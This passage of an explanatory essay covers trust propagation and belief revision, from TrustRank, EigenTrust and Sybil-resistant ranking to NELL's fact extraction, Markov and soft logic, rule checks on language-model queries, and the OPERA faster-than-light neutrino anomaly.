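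The team divided the TrustRank list into groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups. The first five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. In the PageRank list, almost 20% of the second group was spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. Spam sites from the second PageRank group ranked seven groups lower on average under TrustRank.

TrustRank was less useful further down the list. The top ten groups were 86% good, but they held only 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 31% of the eleventh group was spam. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero whether good or bad. The results also depend on one person's judgement, since the same man chose the seeds and marked the sample. He couldn't assess 43 sites, mostly East Asian ones with no English translation, and he would presumably have had the same difficulty choosing seeds among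 them.

### Bad links and bad seeds

Any set of links and seeds produces exactly one set of trust scores, so the calculation always finishes, and nothing in it shows that a link or a seed is bad. Links can't contradict one another the way survey measurements do when a loop fails to close, or the way clues do when a false one leaves a Sudoku with no solution.

In a seven-page example from Gyöngyi and colleagues, a good seed links to one spam page. The spam page scores 0.13, slightly more than a good page that isn't a seed, while a good page with no incoming links scores zero. Spammers can obtain such links by posting on unmoderated message boards. They can also build a *honey pot*, a set of useful pages with hidden links to spam. Good sites link to the useful content, such as copies of software documentation, and the hidden links pass their trust on to the spam.

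A bad seed can do much more harm than a bad link. TrustRank's scores are the average of the scores that each seed would produce alone, so one bad seed out of 178 supplies 1/178 of the trust. If it belongs to a closed group of spam pages that link only to one another, the group keeps that whole share, which is at least as much trust as 174,000 average sites have combined. Good seeds can't offset this, because seeds can only add trust. Using more seeds reduces the harm each bad one can do, but it also gives the inspector more chances to make a mistake.

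### Peers who praise one another

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina applied a similar idea to file sharing a year before TrustRank, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). In a peer-to-peer network, people download files from one another's computers, called peers, and malicious peers may send fake files.

In EigenTrust, each peer rates every other peer by the number of good files it has received from that peer minus the number of bad ones. The method changes negative ratings to zero and scales each peer's ratings to add up to 1, so no peer can gain influence by giving enormous ratings. A peer's overall trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the trust of the peer that gave it.

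Without anchors, a closed group can take over such a network. Suppose Ann and Ben are honest, Max and Mia are not, and all four start with a trust of 0.25. Max and Mia give all their trust to each other. Ann gives all hers to Ben. Ben gives 90% of his to Ann and 10% to Max, who once sent him a good file. Every two rounds, Ann and Ben lose 10% of their trust to Max and Mia, and they never get any back. After 20 rounds their combined trust has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17, and it keeps falling towards zero. Even if Ben had given Max nothing, Max and Mia would have kept half the trust in the network just by joining it and trusting each other.

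EigenTrust prevents this by redirecting a fixed share of all trust, in every round, to a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's designers. If Ann is pre-trusted and the share is 15%, Max and Mia end up with 21% of the trust. If Ben gives Max no trust, Max and Mia end up with none.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted ones and a varying number of malicious ones. When 40% of all peers belonged to a malicious group whose members rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fakes if peers chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were. Some of those fakes came from honest peers, who sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time in the simulation.

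Malicious peers did better when they earned some trust from honest ones. In a network with 50 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted ones and 20 malicious ones, the malicious peers had the most effect when half the files they sent were good. Fakes then made up 28% of all downloads. Malicious peers could spread more fakes for each good file by dividing the work. Some, the "spies", sent only good files and gave their trust to partners who sent only fakes. By supplying 500 good files, such a team could spread about 5,000 fakes, compared with about 2,500 when every malicious peer sent both good files and fakes.

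EigenTrust assumes that peers who send good files also give honest ratings. The spies exploit this assumption by sending good files while giving dishonest ratings. Their record of good files does not reveal the dishonesty.

### Thousands of fake identities

One attacker can also pose as many peers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. EigenTrust directs 10% of downloads to peers with no trust, so that newcomers can earn some. An attacker can flood this pool with thousands of identities and replace each one after it sends a bad file. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that hardly anyone downloads from them. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring the user to solve a puzzle that computers can't.

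*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarises a more general limit that Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005. No symmetric reputation function is proof against fake identities, but some asymmetric ones are. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the members changes nobody's reputation.

Symmetric functions fail against an attacker who copies the whole network. In a network of 1,000 members, the attacker creates 1,000 fakes, one for each member, and gives them the same links among themselves. The two halves are now identical, so a symmetric function has to give the fake copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original. PageRank is symmetric because it gives every page the same fixed base score. As with the 1,000 statements, telling the two halves apart requires an anchor.

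Attackers can still use fakes to exploit a function that has anchors. Prost lists EigenTrust as vulnerable despite its pre-trusted peers, and the TrustRank formula shows how an attacker can gain. Suppose a page receives trust s from outside and normally gets back none of what it passes on. If its owner makes it link only to a fake page that links back, its score rises from s to s/(1 − 0.85²), or 3.6s. More fakes can't raise it further, and the whole group's trust can't exceed s/(1 − 0.85), or 6.7s. With seeds, the gain therefore depends on how much trust reaches the group from outside, whereas in PageRank every new fake adds a fixed score of its own.

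A method called *maximum flow* removes even this gain. It treats links as pipes of limited width and measures your trust in someone by how much could flow from you to them. Any flow to an attacker has to pass through links from people outside the attacker's group, so adding fakes behind those links doesn't increase it.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build on maximum flow in *Anduin*, a rating system for AI agents that buy online services. The anchors are the services a buyer already pays. Trust flows from the buyer to those services, then to other buyers who have paid them, and finally to new services that those other buyers use. The amount paid limits how much trust each link can carry. An attacker can make payments to itself at almost no cost, but to connect its fake buyers to the real ones it has to spend money at services it doesn't own.

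Pure maximum flow often gives several services the same top score, so the team also designed looser versions that separate them better. They tested these on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. For 23.6% of buyers, the best version's first suggestion was the next new service they paid, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method based on similar customers.

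That is a large improvement, but the sums are small. The average buyer in the record spent about $37, so misleading one would cost about $7.50 at the same rate. Ramji and colleagues also assume that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already pays, which rules out a captured anchor.

Prost's design for a scientific publishing network, which nobody has built yet, combines seed-based trust with other signals. A member's overall rank depends on their weakest signal, so an attacker has to raise all of them. In simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank unless they kept their manipulation small, but the defense also made honest members' ranks match the quality of their work less closely.

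### Seeds in every community

Trust can also fail to reach honest people if the seeds are in the wrong places. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes SybilRank, a system for finding fake accounts. It relies on fake accounts having few friendships with real users. Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million accounts, tested the system in 2012.

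SybilRank starts with all the trust on the seeds, and in each round every account divides its trust equally among its friends. Unlike TrustRank, it never sends fresh trust to the seeds, because that would favour any fakes close to them. It stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, when trust has spread fairly evenly among the real users but little has reached the fakes. If it kept going, every account's trust would become proportional to its number of friends, regardless of where the seeds were. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts with the lowest results as the most suspicious.

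Cao and colleagues assumed that real users are well connected and that fake accounts befriend them at random. They proved that the number of fakes that outrank real users is then at most proportional to the number of friendships between the two groups, multiplied by the logarithm of the network's size. Creating more fakes doesn't raise this limit much unless real users accept them as friends.

But real users often form communities with few links between them. The team simulated a network of five communities of 2,000 people each, with four of them joined only to the fifth. Spreading 50 seeds across all five gave better results than putting them all in the fifth. For Tuenti, the team used a program to divide the network into communities. People then inspected about 100 accounts, four from each large community, and the team used those that passed as seeds.

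Tuenti's staff then checked samples from the bottom of the resulting list. Almost all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported as suspicious were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that checking the lowest 200,000 accounts would take 570 working hours and find some 180,000 fakes, while finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

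Above the lowest 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, because some fakes had made many real friends. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so we can't work out from these figures how many SybilRank missed. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, a later system that also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. In a test at Tuenti, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that were fake) was up to ten times SybilRank's.

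### How few labels are enough?

About 100 inspections were enough to rank 11 million accounts, which suggests that a large network might need very few verified starting points. In an extreme version of this problem from machine learning, a program has to sort a huge collection of images with only one labelled example of each kind.

*Label propagation*, the method of Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, links each image to the ones most like it. To separate handwritten 0s from 1s, it fixes the score of the labelled 0 at 0 and the labelled 1 at 1. It gives every other image the average score of its neighbours, and classifies the image as a 1 if its score is above ½. These scores minimise the sum of squared differences across the links. The calculation is the same as for a levelling network in which every measured height difference is zero and two heights are fixed.

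Nadler, Srebro and Zhou proved that this breaks down if the number of unlabelled images keeps growing while the labels stay few. Nearly all the images end up with almost the same score, and the scores change sharply only next to the labelled ones.

A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the 0s and the 1s form two groups, each so densely linked that its unlabelled images all have nearly the same score. The labelled 0 has ten links to its group, and the labelled 1 has twelve links to its group. If one stray link joins the two groups, the unlabelled 0s score about 0.08 and the unlabelled 1s about 0.93, so the method sorts every image correctly.

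In a larger collection, more images fall between the two groups, so there are more stray links. With 1,000 of them, the 0s score 0.54 and the 1s score 0.55. Both scores are above ½, so the method classifies every image as a 1, even though 1,000 stray links may be a tiny share of the total. If all the 0s scored 0 and all the 1s scored 1, each stray link would add 1 to the sum of squares, for a total of 1,000. Giving everything a score of about 0.55 creates large differences only at the 22 links next to the labelled images, for a total of about 5.4. Both scores are above ½ only because the labelled 1 happens to have two more links than the labelled 0.

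The 1s still score slightly higher than the 0s, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Poisson learning, which Calder and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects this. It treats the labelled 1 as a source that feeds a steady flow into the network and the labelled 0 as a drain that removes the same amount, instead of holding their scores fixed. It then shifts all the scores so that their average, weighted by each image's number of links, is zero.

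In the example, all the flow has to cross the stray links from the 1s to the 0s, so the scores must be higher on the 1s' side. If half a unit flows across 1,000 links and the two groups are the same size, the 1s score about +0.00025 and the 0s about −0.00025. The difference is tiny, but the signs are right, so every unlabelled image gets the correct label.

Poisson learning still cannot correct a wrong label. If someone swaps the two labels, the source and the drain switch places and every answer reverses, as happens with a false anchor among the 1,000 statements.

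## NELL, a fact base built by machine reading: weighing uncertain facts against uncertain rules

Facts, unlike web links, can contradict one another. Nothing is both a city and a person, so a program that finds both claims about the same name can detect that at least one is wrong. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used rules like this in the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that collected facts from the web. It started on 12 January 2010 and was meant to run forever (Mitchell, 2014, *Never Ending Language Learning*).

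Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe a 67-day run of NELL. The researchers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 examples, roughly 2,000 in all. From these NELL collected 242,453 new facts, about a hundred for every example.

### Learning from its own answers

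NELL had four ways of finding facts. One component learned phrases, such as "mayor of X", from two billion sentences. Another searched web pages for lists and tables. A third classified names by their form, treating a name ending in "college" as probably a university. The fourth inferred new facts from old ones using rules it had learned, such as the rule that a team that won the Stanley Cup plays in the National Hockey League.

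Each component proposed candidate facts with a probability. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 90%, or if several components proposed it with lower probabilities. It then used its beliefs as training examples in the next round. Researchers call such examples *pseudo-labels*, meaning answers that a model produces and then treats as correct. NELL never withdrew a belief in this run.

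The phrase component calculated a fact's probability as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of trusted phrases that produced the fact. One phrase gave 50%, and four gave 94%, which was enough to promote the fact without other support. This formula would be right if each phrase were wrong half the time and the errors were independent, but phrases NELL learned from the same beliefs often shared their errors.

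NELL's errors could build on one another, a problem researchers call *semantic drift*. For example, NELL correctly classified cookies as baked goods, but its phrase component found the word in sentences about web browsers and learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good. That phrase produced "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on a computer. The component that classified names by their form also labelled these a baked good because the name ended in "cookies", so NELL promoted the false fact. NELL could then use it to learn more phrases about browsers.

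Carlson and colleagues measured the drift by having people judge 100 random beliefs from each third of the run. The last column gives the number of false beliefs estimated from these samples.

| Rounds | New beliefs | Estimated precision | Implied false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

With samples of this size, each precision figure could be off by six to ten percentage points, but the decline is much larger. Precision fell partly because of drift and partly because NELL found the easiest facts first.

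Precision over time varied widely by category. In samples of 25, all the scientists from the last third were correct. Precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, while NELL added them faster than ever, with 2,472 in the last third. Casino spam had led it to classify "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as a card game.

### What the rules and the people caught

NELL didn't promote a name to a category if its fact base already placed the name in a conflicting one. It also checked types, so in "X is a city in Y", X had to be at least a candidate city and Y at least a candidate country. The rules also supplied counterexamples, so NELL could discard a phrase as too general if it picked out both cities and people.

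These checks work only if NELL already contains an entry that conflicts with the error. To reject "persistent cookies" as a baked good, it would have needed an entry classifying them as, say, a kind of file. The type checks were also loose. NELL recorded Dublin Airport as a city in Ireland, which the check allowed as long as the airport was a candidate city. It recorded "PC" as Microsoft Office's product type because the rule accepted any item as a type.

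People did little to correct NELL during the run. After every ten rounds, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the inference rules it had learned, and 92% were approved overall. One rejected rule would have labeled any blog in the media business a New York newspaper. Carlson and colleagues did not run NELL without these reviews, so the effect of the reviews is unknown. It can't have been large, because the rule component was the sole source of only 1,914 beliefs, less than 1% of the total.

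The team planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, with NELL querying people about whatever it rated as uncertain. That time might be best spent checking the phrases NELL uses to extract facts. A person can reject a phrase such as "X are enabled in" in seconds, which prevents every false fact it would have produced.

When NELL accepted a wrong fact first, its rules then blocked facts that contradicted it. Jiang, Lowd and Dou (2012) give an example in *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic*. NELL had promoted "Los Angeles county" as a city early on. Stronger evidence later suggested that it was a county, but NELL rejected the correct answer because its rules didn't allow anything to be both. To avoid depending on the order in which facts arrive, a program has to weigh all the candidate facts together.

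### Markov logic: a weight for every rule

One way to do this is a *Markov logic network*, which Richardson and Domingos (2006) introduced in *Markov logic networks*. Every rule has a weight, and an assignment becomes less probable with each instance of a rule that it breaks. "Athletes are people", for example, has one instance for every name in the database. The probability of an assignment is

P = (1/Z) exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …),

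where w₁ is the weight of the first rule and n₁ is the number of its instances that the assignment satisfies. Z is the sum of the exponentials for all possible assignments, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose there are two facts, "Kyrgyzstan has a capital" and "Kyrgyzstan is a country", and one rule of weight 2, "if it has a capital, it is a country". An assignment of true or false to each fact scores e² (about 7.39) if it satisfies the rule and e⁰ (1) if it breaks it.

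| Has a capital | Is a country | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.39 | 31.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.39 | 31.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.39 | 31.9% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 4.3% |

Verified facts enter the network as fixed values. If someone verifies that Kyrgyzstan has a capital, the first two rows drop out, and the probability that it is a country rises from 64% to 7.39/8.39, or 88%. The probability rises by the same amount if the person is mistaken, and no weight in the network can overturn the fixed value.

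Finite weights also let people use rules that contradict one another. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to write down rules about their university department, such as "each student has at most one adviser", and the 96 rules they collected were inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, but the rules in Markov logic are soft constraints, so the most probable assignments are those for which the violated rules have the least total weight. Ordinary logic is the limiting case in which all the weights are infinite.

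Exact calculation is hard because Z sums over every assignment, and each added fact doubles the number of assignments. The general problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems of finding the most coherent set of beliefs or the table of lowest rank. Richardson and Domingos therefore estimate probabilities by sampling. Their program keeps the verified facts fixed and repeatedly redraws each of the others at random, using the current values of the facts that share a rule with it. It estimates a fact's probability as the proportion of rounds in which the fact comes out true.

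Sampling can get stuck. In the example of the 1,000 statements, two opposite assignments satisfy every relation, but a program that changes one statement at a time has to break relations to get from one to the other. With large weights it almost never does, so it may give a probability near 1 to whichever assignment it reached first. Running it several times from different starting points, as Richardson and Domingos do, helps reveal the problem.

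### Soft logic: facts that are partly true

*Probabilistic soft logic* avoids the search by letting a fact take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) set out the method in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*. The value of "A and B" is A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The penalty for the rule "A and B imply C" is the amount by which C falls short of this value, multiplied by the rule's weight:

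penalty = w × max(0, A + B − 1 − C).

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, "A and B" has the value 0.7, so the rule has no penalty when C is at least 0.7. If C is only 0.5, the penalty is the shortfall of 0.2 times the weight. Some versions square the shortfall.

As the values change, each penalty stays at zero up to a certain point and then rises steadily. Finding the values that minimize the sum of these penalties is a convex problem, like minimizing the nuclear norm of a table of ratings, so any local minimum is also the lowest overall. If facts can only be true or false, a program can't improve their values in small steps, and finding the best assignment is NP-hard.

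People who need yes-or-no answers can round the results. Bach and colleagues describe a rounding method for this. The total weight of the rules it satisfies is, on average, at least 75% of the highest total that any true-or-false assignment could reach.

However, allowing statements to be partly true can hide a contradiction. Suppose the rules require each of three statements to be the opposite of the other two, which is impossible if statements are only true or false. If all three have the value 0.5, every pair adds up to 1 and no rule is broken. Setting every fact to 0.5 also satisfies any if-then, either-or or not-both rule that links two or more facts.

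Anchoring the first statement at 1 brings the contradiction back. With squared penalties, the best value for each of the other two is ⅓, and each pair then misses its required total by ⅓. Surveyors do much the same when a levelling loop fails to close, spreading the error over its legs.

### Cleaning up NELL's facts

By its 165th round, NELL had collected about 1.2 million candidate category labels, 100,000 candidate relations between names, and 440,000 promoted facts. *Knowledge Graph Identification* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013) used soft logic to decide which of these to accept. A *knowledge graph* is a network of facts in which names are points and relations are links between them.

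NELL had labelled Kyrgyzstan both a country and a bird. It also had candidate facts under six spellings of the name, including "kyrgystan" and "kyrgyz republic". Under one of these, it had high confidence in the fact that the capital was Bishkek. In the soft-logic program, one rule passes facts between names that probably mean the same thing, another labels anything with a capital as a country, and a third rules out being both a country and a bird. Together, these rules use the evidence about Bishkek to support the country label for Kyrgyzstan and lower confidence in the bird label.

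Jiang and colleagues had already applied Markov logic to the same round of NELL. They treated the rules about categories as unbreakable and fixed NELL's original examples as true or false. They treated everything NELL had promoted since then only as evidence, so their method could reject a promoted fact, such as Los Angeles county being a city. They also had people label 4,511 facts, mostly about sport, for testing. The table compares the results using F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of true facts that a method accepts).

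| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL's own promotions | 80% | 58% | 0.673 |
| NELL's confidence scores, with a cut-off | 78% | 88% | 0.828 |
| Markov logic | 84% | 84% | 0.836 |
| Soft logic | 78% | 94% | 0.853 |
| Soft logic without the category rules | 81% | 84% | 0.826 |
| Soft logic on all the facts at once | 71% | 93% | 0.804 |

Most of the improvement over NELL came from accepting every candidate whose average confidence was above 0.45, which involves no rules. Adding the category rules to soft logic raised F1 by less than 0.03, by recovering true facts rather than rejecting false ones. The category rules were more useful for ranking in the Markov logic tests, where adding them to the best version raised a score for placing true facts above false ones from 0.823 to 0.899.

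The last row is the most realistic test because it covers all the candidates. The other logic results came from small neighbourhoods around the test facts, which left out many candidates that might have contradicted those facts. When Pujara and colleagues ran soft logic on all the candidates, it produced 4.9 million facts in 130 minutes, but it scored lower than the simple cut-off. They considered a run of this size infeasible for Markov logic. They suspected that the lower score came from the rule weights, which the program had learned on the small neighbourhoods. During that learning, the weight of the rule against conflicting categories had fallen sharply.

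The same approach did much better on a music database to which Pujara and colleagues had added errors. It raised F1 from 0.634 to 0.823. The added errors were random and mostly had low confidence, whereas NELL's errors, such as the casino phrases, tended to support one another.

### Where the weights come from

People can set weights by hand. For the music database, Pujara and colleagues gave each candidate fact a weight of 1 and each category rule a weight of 100. A program can also learn weights from verified facts. It raises a rule's weight if the rule holds more often among those facts than the current weights predict, and lowers it if less often. In the example with one rule, if 88 of 100 places known to have a capital are countries, the best weight is the natural logarithm of 88/12, or about 2.

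Jiang and colleagues learned at most six weights, which determined how far to trust NELL's various confidence scores. They used 9,887 labelled facts to do this, many more than the verified facts NELL started with. One version of their system had an F1 of 0.822 with learned weights and 0.721 with every weight set to 1.

A program that also generates the rules needs some protection against accidental patterns. *CLARK* (Khan, Gherardini and colleagues, 2026) applies a relative of Markov logic to medical records. One of its methods keeps a new rule only if it improves predictions for patients whose records weren't used to generate it. The system then drops rules whose weights are unstable.

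A wrong rule with a high weight can override correct evidence. Texas, for example, has a capital but isn't a country. Suppose the rule that anything with a capital is a country has a weight of 5, and the evidence that Texas is not a country has a weight of 3. The rule outweighs the evidence by 2, so the program gives an 88% probability that Texas is a country. If the rule's weight were 2, the probability would be 27%.

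People have to verify both facts to see that the rule fails for Texas. If they establish only that Texas is not a country, a rule of weight 5 makes it 99.3% probable that Texas has no capital, unless there is other evidence. Even when both facts are verified, the program keeps running without reporting the violation, so someone has to look for violated rules or use such cases to relearn the weights. If all the verified examples are countries, the rule will appear to have no exceptions.

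### Rules as checks on language models

Language models have since taken over much of the reading. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes older extraction methods as largely superseded for varied, free-form text. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a check of 6,014 facts extracted by a language model found problems in 2.4%, and seven faulty facts influenced later searches before they were corrected. Of NELL's early beliefs, 10% were false, but the two figures aren't comparable because the check on the language model tested whether the source supported each fact. A false claim that the model copied accurately would pass.

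Rules are still useful after extraction. According to *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026), many systems let a language model propose facts and then filter them with fixed checks. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) adds a repair step, in which a second language model receives each list of broken rules and makes corrections until no new violations appear. In one case, a rule check found that an entry didn't name its training dataset, and the repair model added it from the original sources.

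Other systems use weighted rules to combine models' judgments or, like BeliefBank, to correct a model's answers about the world. *PRIMT* (2025) applies soft logic to labels from a language model and a model that also interprets images. If the two agree on a label and either is highly confident, the rules favour that label, so they would also strongly support a mistake that both models made.

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) measured how well rules detect a language model's mistakes in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* Seven models answered questions by writing queries to UniProt, a large protein database. The team checked the queries against UniProt's *ontology*, a formal description of its categories and relations maintained by its experts. The checks flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, so a flag was hardly more informative than a random one.

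Many of the rules didn't fit the data. One required decimal numbers for a property whose 139 values are all whole numbers. When two people examined a sample of 32 false alarms, they agreed that 17 came from queries using a term not defined in the ontology. Rules derived from the database itself flagged only 3.5% of correct answers but caught just 8.2% of wrong ones.

Flagging correct answers by mistake rarely made them wrong. When the team told a model which rule its query had broken and let it try again, 28% of the flagged wrong answers became right and 1% of the flagged correct answers became wrong.

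The missed errors are harder to fix with better rules, because most of them broke no rule. In an example from Orzechowski and colleagues, a model is asked who founded Dublin but looks up the people born there. The query links people to a city, as the rules require, but answers a different question. The team also altered correct queries to change their meaning but keep their form, for instance by asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. Neither the experts' rules nor those derived from the data caught any of the 245 altered queries.

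Showing a model the rules in advance made its remaining mistakes harder to catch. When the model's instructions included the experts' rules, those rules caught 14 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers than when the instructions included the rules derived from the data.

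## The faster-than-light neutrino result: whether the fact or the rule should give way

In September 2011 physicists had to choose between the rule that nothing travels faster than light and a measurement that the team behind it had checked for months. The measurement came from OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, which was receiving a beam of neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. Neutrinos pass easily through rock. Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, which would have put them 18 metres ahead of light.

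Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, gave this figure a statistical error of 6.9 ns and a systematic error (possible bias from the equipment and method) of 7.4 ns. The combined error is about 10 ns, so the result was six standard deviations from zero. If the errors behaved as stated, chance would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion tries. By July 2012, however, the team had found two faults in its timing equipment, and the corrected figure was 6.5 ns, with errors of about 7 and 8 ns, which is consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

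So physicists rejected the measurement and kept the rule. Most had expected this before anyone found the faults. Whether that expectation was justified is a question for *belief revision*, the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it.

### A loose fibre

The arrival time depended on a chain of other measurements. Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 cm by carrying positions from satellite receivers outside the mountain down to the detector. Matching satellite receivers and atomic clocks, checked by the Swiss and German metrology institutes, kept CERN and Gran Sasso on the same time to within a few nanoseconds. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time signal from the surface to OPERA's master clock, which took about 41,000 ns. The team had measured this delay in 2006 and again, by a different method, in 2007, and corrected for it, allowing an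 error of 1 ns.

Nobody could time a single neutrino's departure, because CERN made them by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses 10,500 ns long. The team therefore compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos and looked for the time shift that best aligned them. This comparison was an obvious possible source of error, so in late October and early November 2011 CERN sent pulses only 3 ns long, 524 ns apart, which let the team match each neutrino to its pulse. Twenty neutrinos again arrived about 62 ns early. Reich reported in *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* that most physicists were still sceptical. The repeat ruled out a mistake in matching neutrinos to protons, but it used the same fibre and clock.

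In December the team measured the fibre again and found the delay 73 ns longer than before. A badly connected cable was letting too little light reach the master clock's receiver, which made it respond late. The clock therefore ran behind and stamped every neutrino 73 ns too early. When the team reconnected the cable properly, the delay returned to its earlier value. The other fault was that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made some time stamps up to 74 ns too late. Correcting only the fibre delay would have changed the neutrinos' arrival from 60.7 ns early to about 12 ns late.

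### Five sentences that can't all be true

The conflict of September 2011 comes down to five sentences, each of which a careful physicist had reason to believe.

| | Sentence | What giving it up would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OPERA's records put the neutrinos 60 ns ahead of light. | Someone misread or miscopied the records. |
| 2 | The timing equipment was working as calibrated. | A clock, cable or receiver was faulty. |
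| 3 | The distance was right to within 20 cm. | The survey was wrong by about 18 metres. |
| 4 | If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the neutrinos travelled faster than light. | The analysis was wrong, for example in matching neutrinos to protons. |
| 5 | Nothing travels faster than light. | Physics needs a new theory. |

All 31 ways to remove one or more of these sentences restore consistency, but only the five that remove a single sentence are minimal. Removing both 2 and 3, for example, discards one more belief than necessary.

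Logic alone doesn't settle which of the five sentences to reject. Sentences 1 to 4 imply that something travelled faster than light. Sentences 1, 3, 4 and 5 imply that the timing equipment was faulty. Both arguments are valid, and the contradiction shows only that at least one sentence is false, just as a levelling loop that fails to close shows only that at least one measurement is wrong. Surveyors can check for blunders by comparing overlapping loops, but OPERA had one fibre and one master clock, so it had nothing to compare them with.

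Evidence from outside the experiment did favour some of the choices. Adam and colleagues cite neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987, whose speed matched that of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA measured an excess of 25 parts in a million. At that speed, the supernova's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light, but they came only a few hours before it. Someone who wanted to give up sentence 5 could reply that the supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, and that perhaps only energetic neutrinos travel faster than light. The team looked for such an effect by splitting some of its events at 20 billion electronvolts. If the effect were real, the less energetic group should have been slower. That group arrived 53 ns early and the other 67 ns early, but each figure had an error of about 18 ns, so the comparison could not show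 whether speed depended on energy. Still, giving up the rule required a further assumption, which giving up trust in the timing equipment did not.

### Adding and removing beliefs

The standard theory of belief revision comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and goes by their initials, AGM. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already contains everything that follows from it. Nobody actually sees all the consequences of what they believe, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing. The theory has three operations:

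- *Expansion*, written K + p, adds a sentence p and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The *Levi identity* builds revision out of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p,

where ¬p means "not p". To accept that OPERA's neutrinos beat light, a physicist first gives up the belief that they didn't, including any general rule that implies it, and then adds the new belief. Without the first step the beliefs would contradict one another, and anything would follow from them.

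AGM also sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet. *Success* requires that the new sentence always be among the revised beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. Other postulates express *minimal change*. For instance, if the new sentence contradicts nothing in K, revision must add it and leave everything else alone.

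When a new sentence contradicts old beliefs, though, the basic postulates even permit someone to discard every old belief and keep only the new sentence and its consequences. A physicist who accepted OPERA's result could also give up their belief about the boiling point of water without violating any postulate. Later theorists, starting with Rohit Parikh, added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new one.

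AGM's own method of contraction starts from the largest sets of beliefs that avoid the unwanted conclusion. If we apply it directly to the five OPERA sentences, with contradiction as the unwanted conclusion, we get five sets, each missing one sentence. The person selects the best set or sets and keeps only the sentences they share. Selecting one set means blaming one sentence. Selecting both the set without 2 and the set without 4 keeps sentences 1, 3 and 5 and leaves open whether the equipment or the analysis was at fault, which is roughly where sceptical physicists stood in September 2011. But if the person has no preference among the five sets, they keep none of the sentences, because no sentence is in all five sets.

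### What to give up first

Gärdenfors called this preference *epistemic entrenchment*. He ranked beliefs by how useful they are in explaining things, with the lowest-ranked given up first, so laws of nature should normally outrank single facts. On this view, sentence 5 would be kept, and the physicists' instinct was sound.

The ordering has to meet some logical conditions. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, since nobody can give up q and consistently keep p. "Nothing travels faster than light" therefore can't be more entrenched than the weaker claim "neutrinos don't travel faster than light". The conjunction "p and q" must be exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q.

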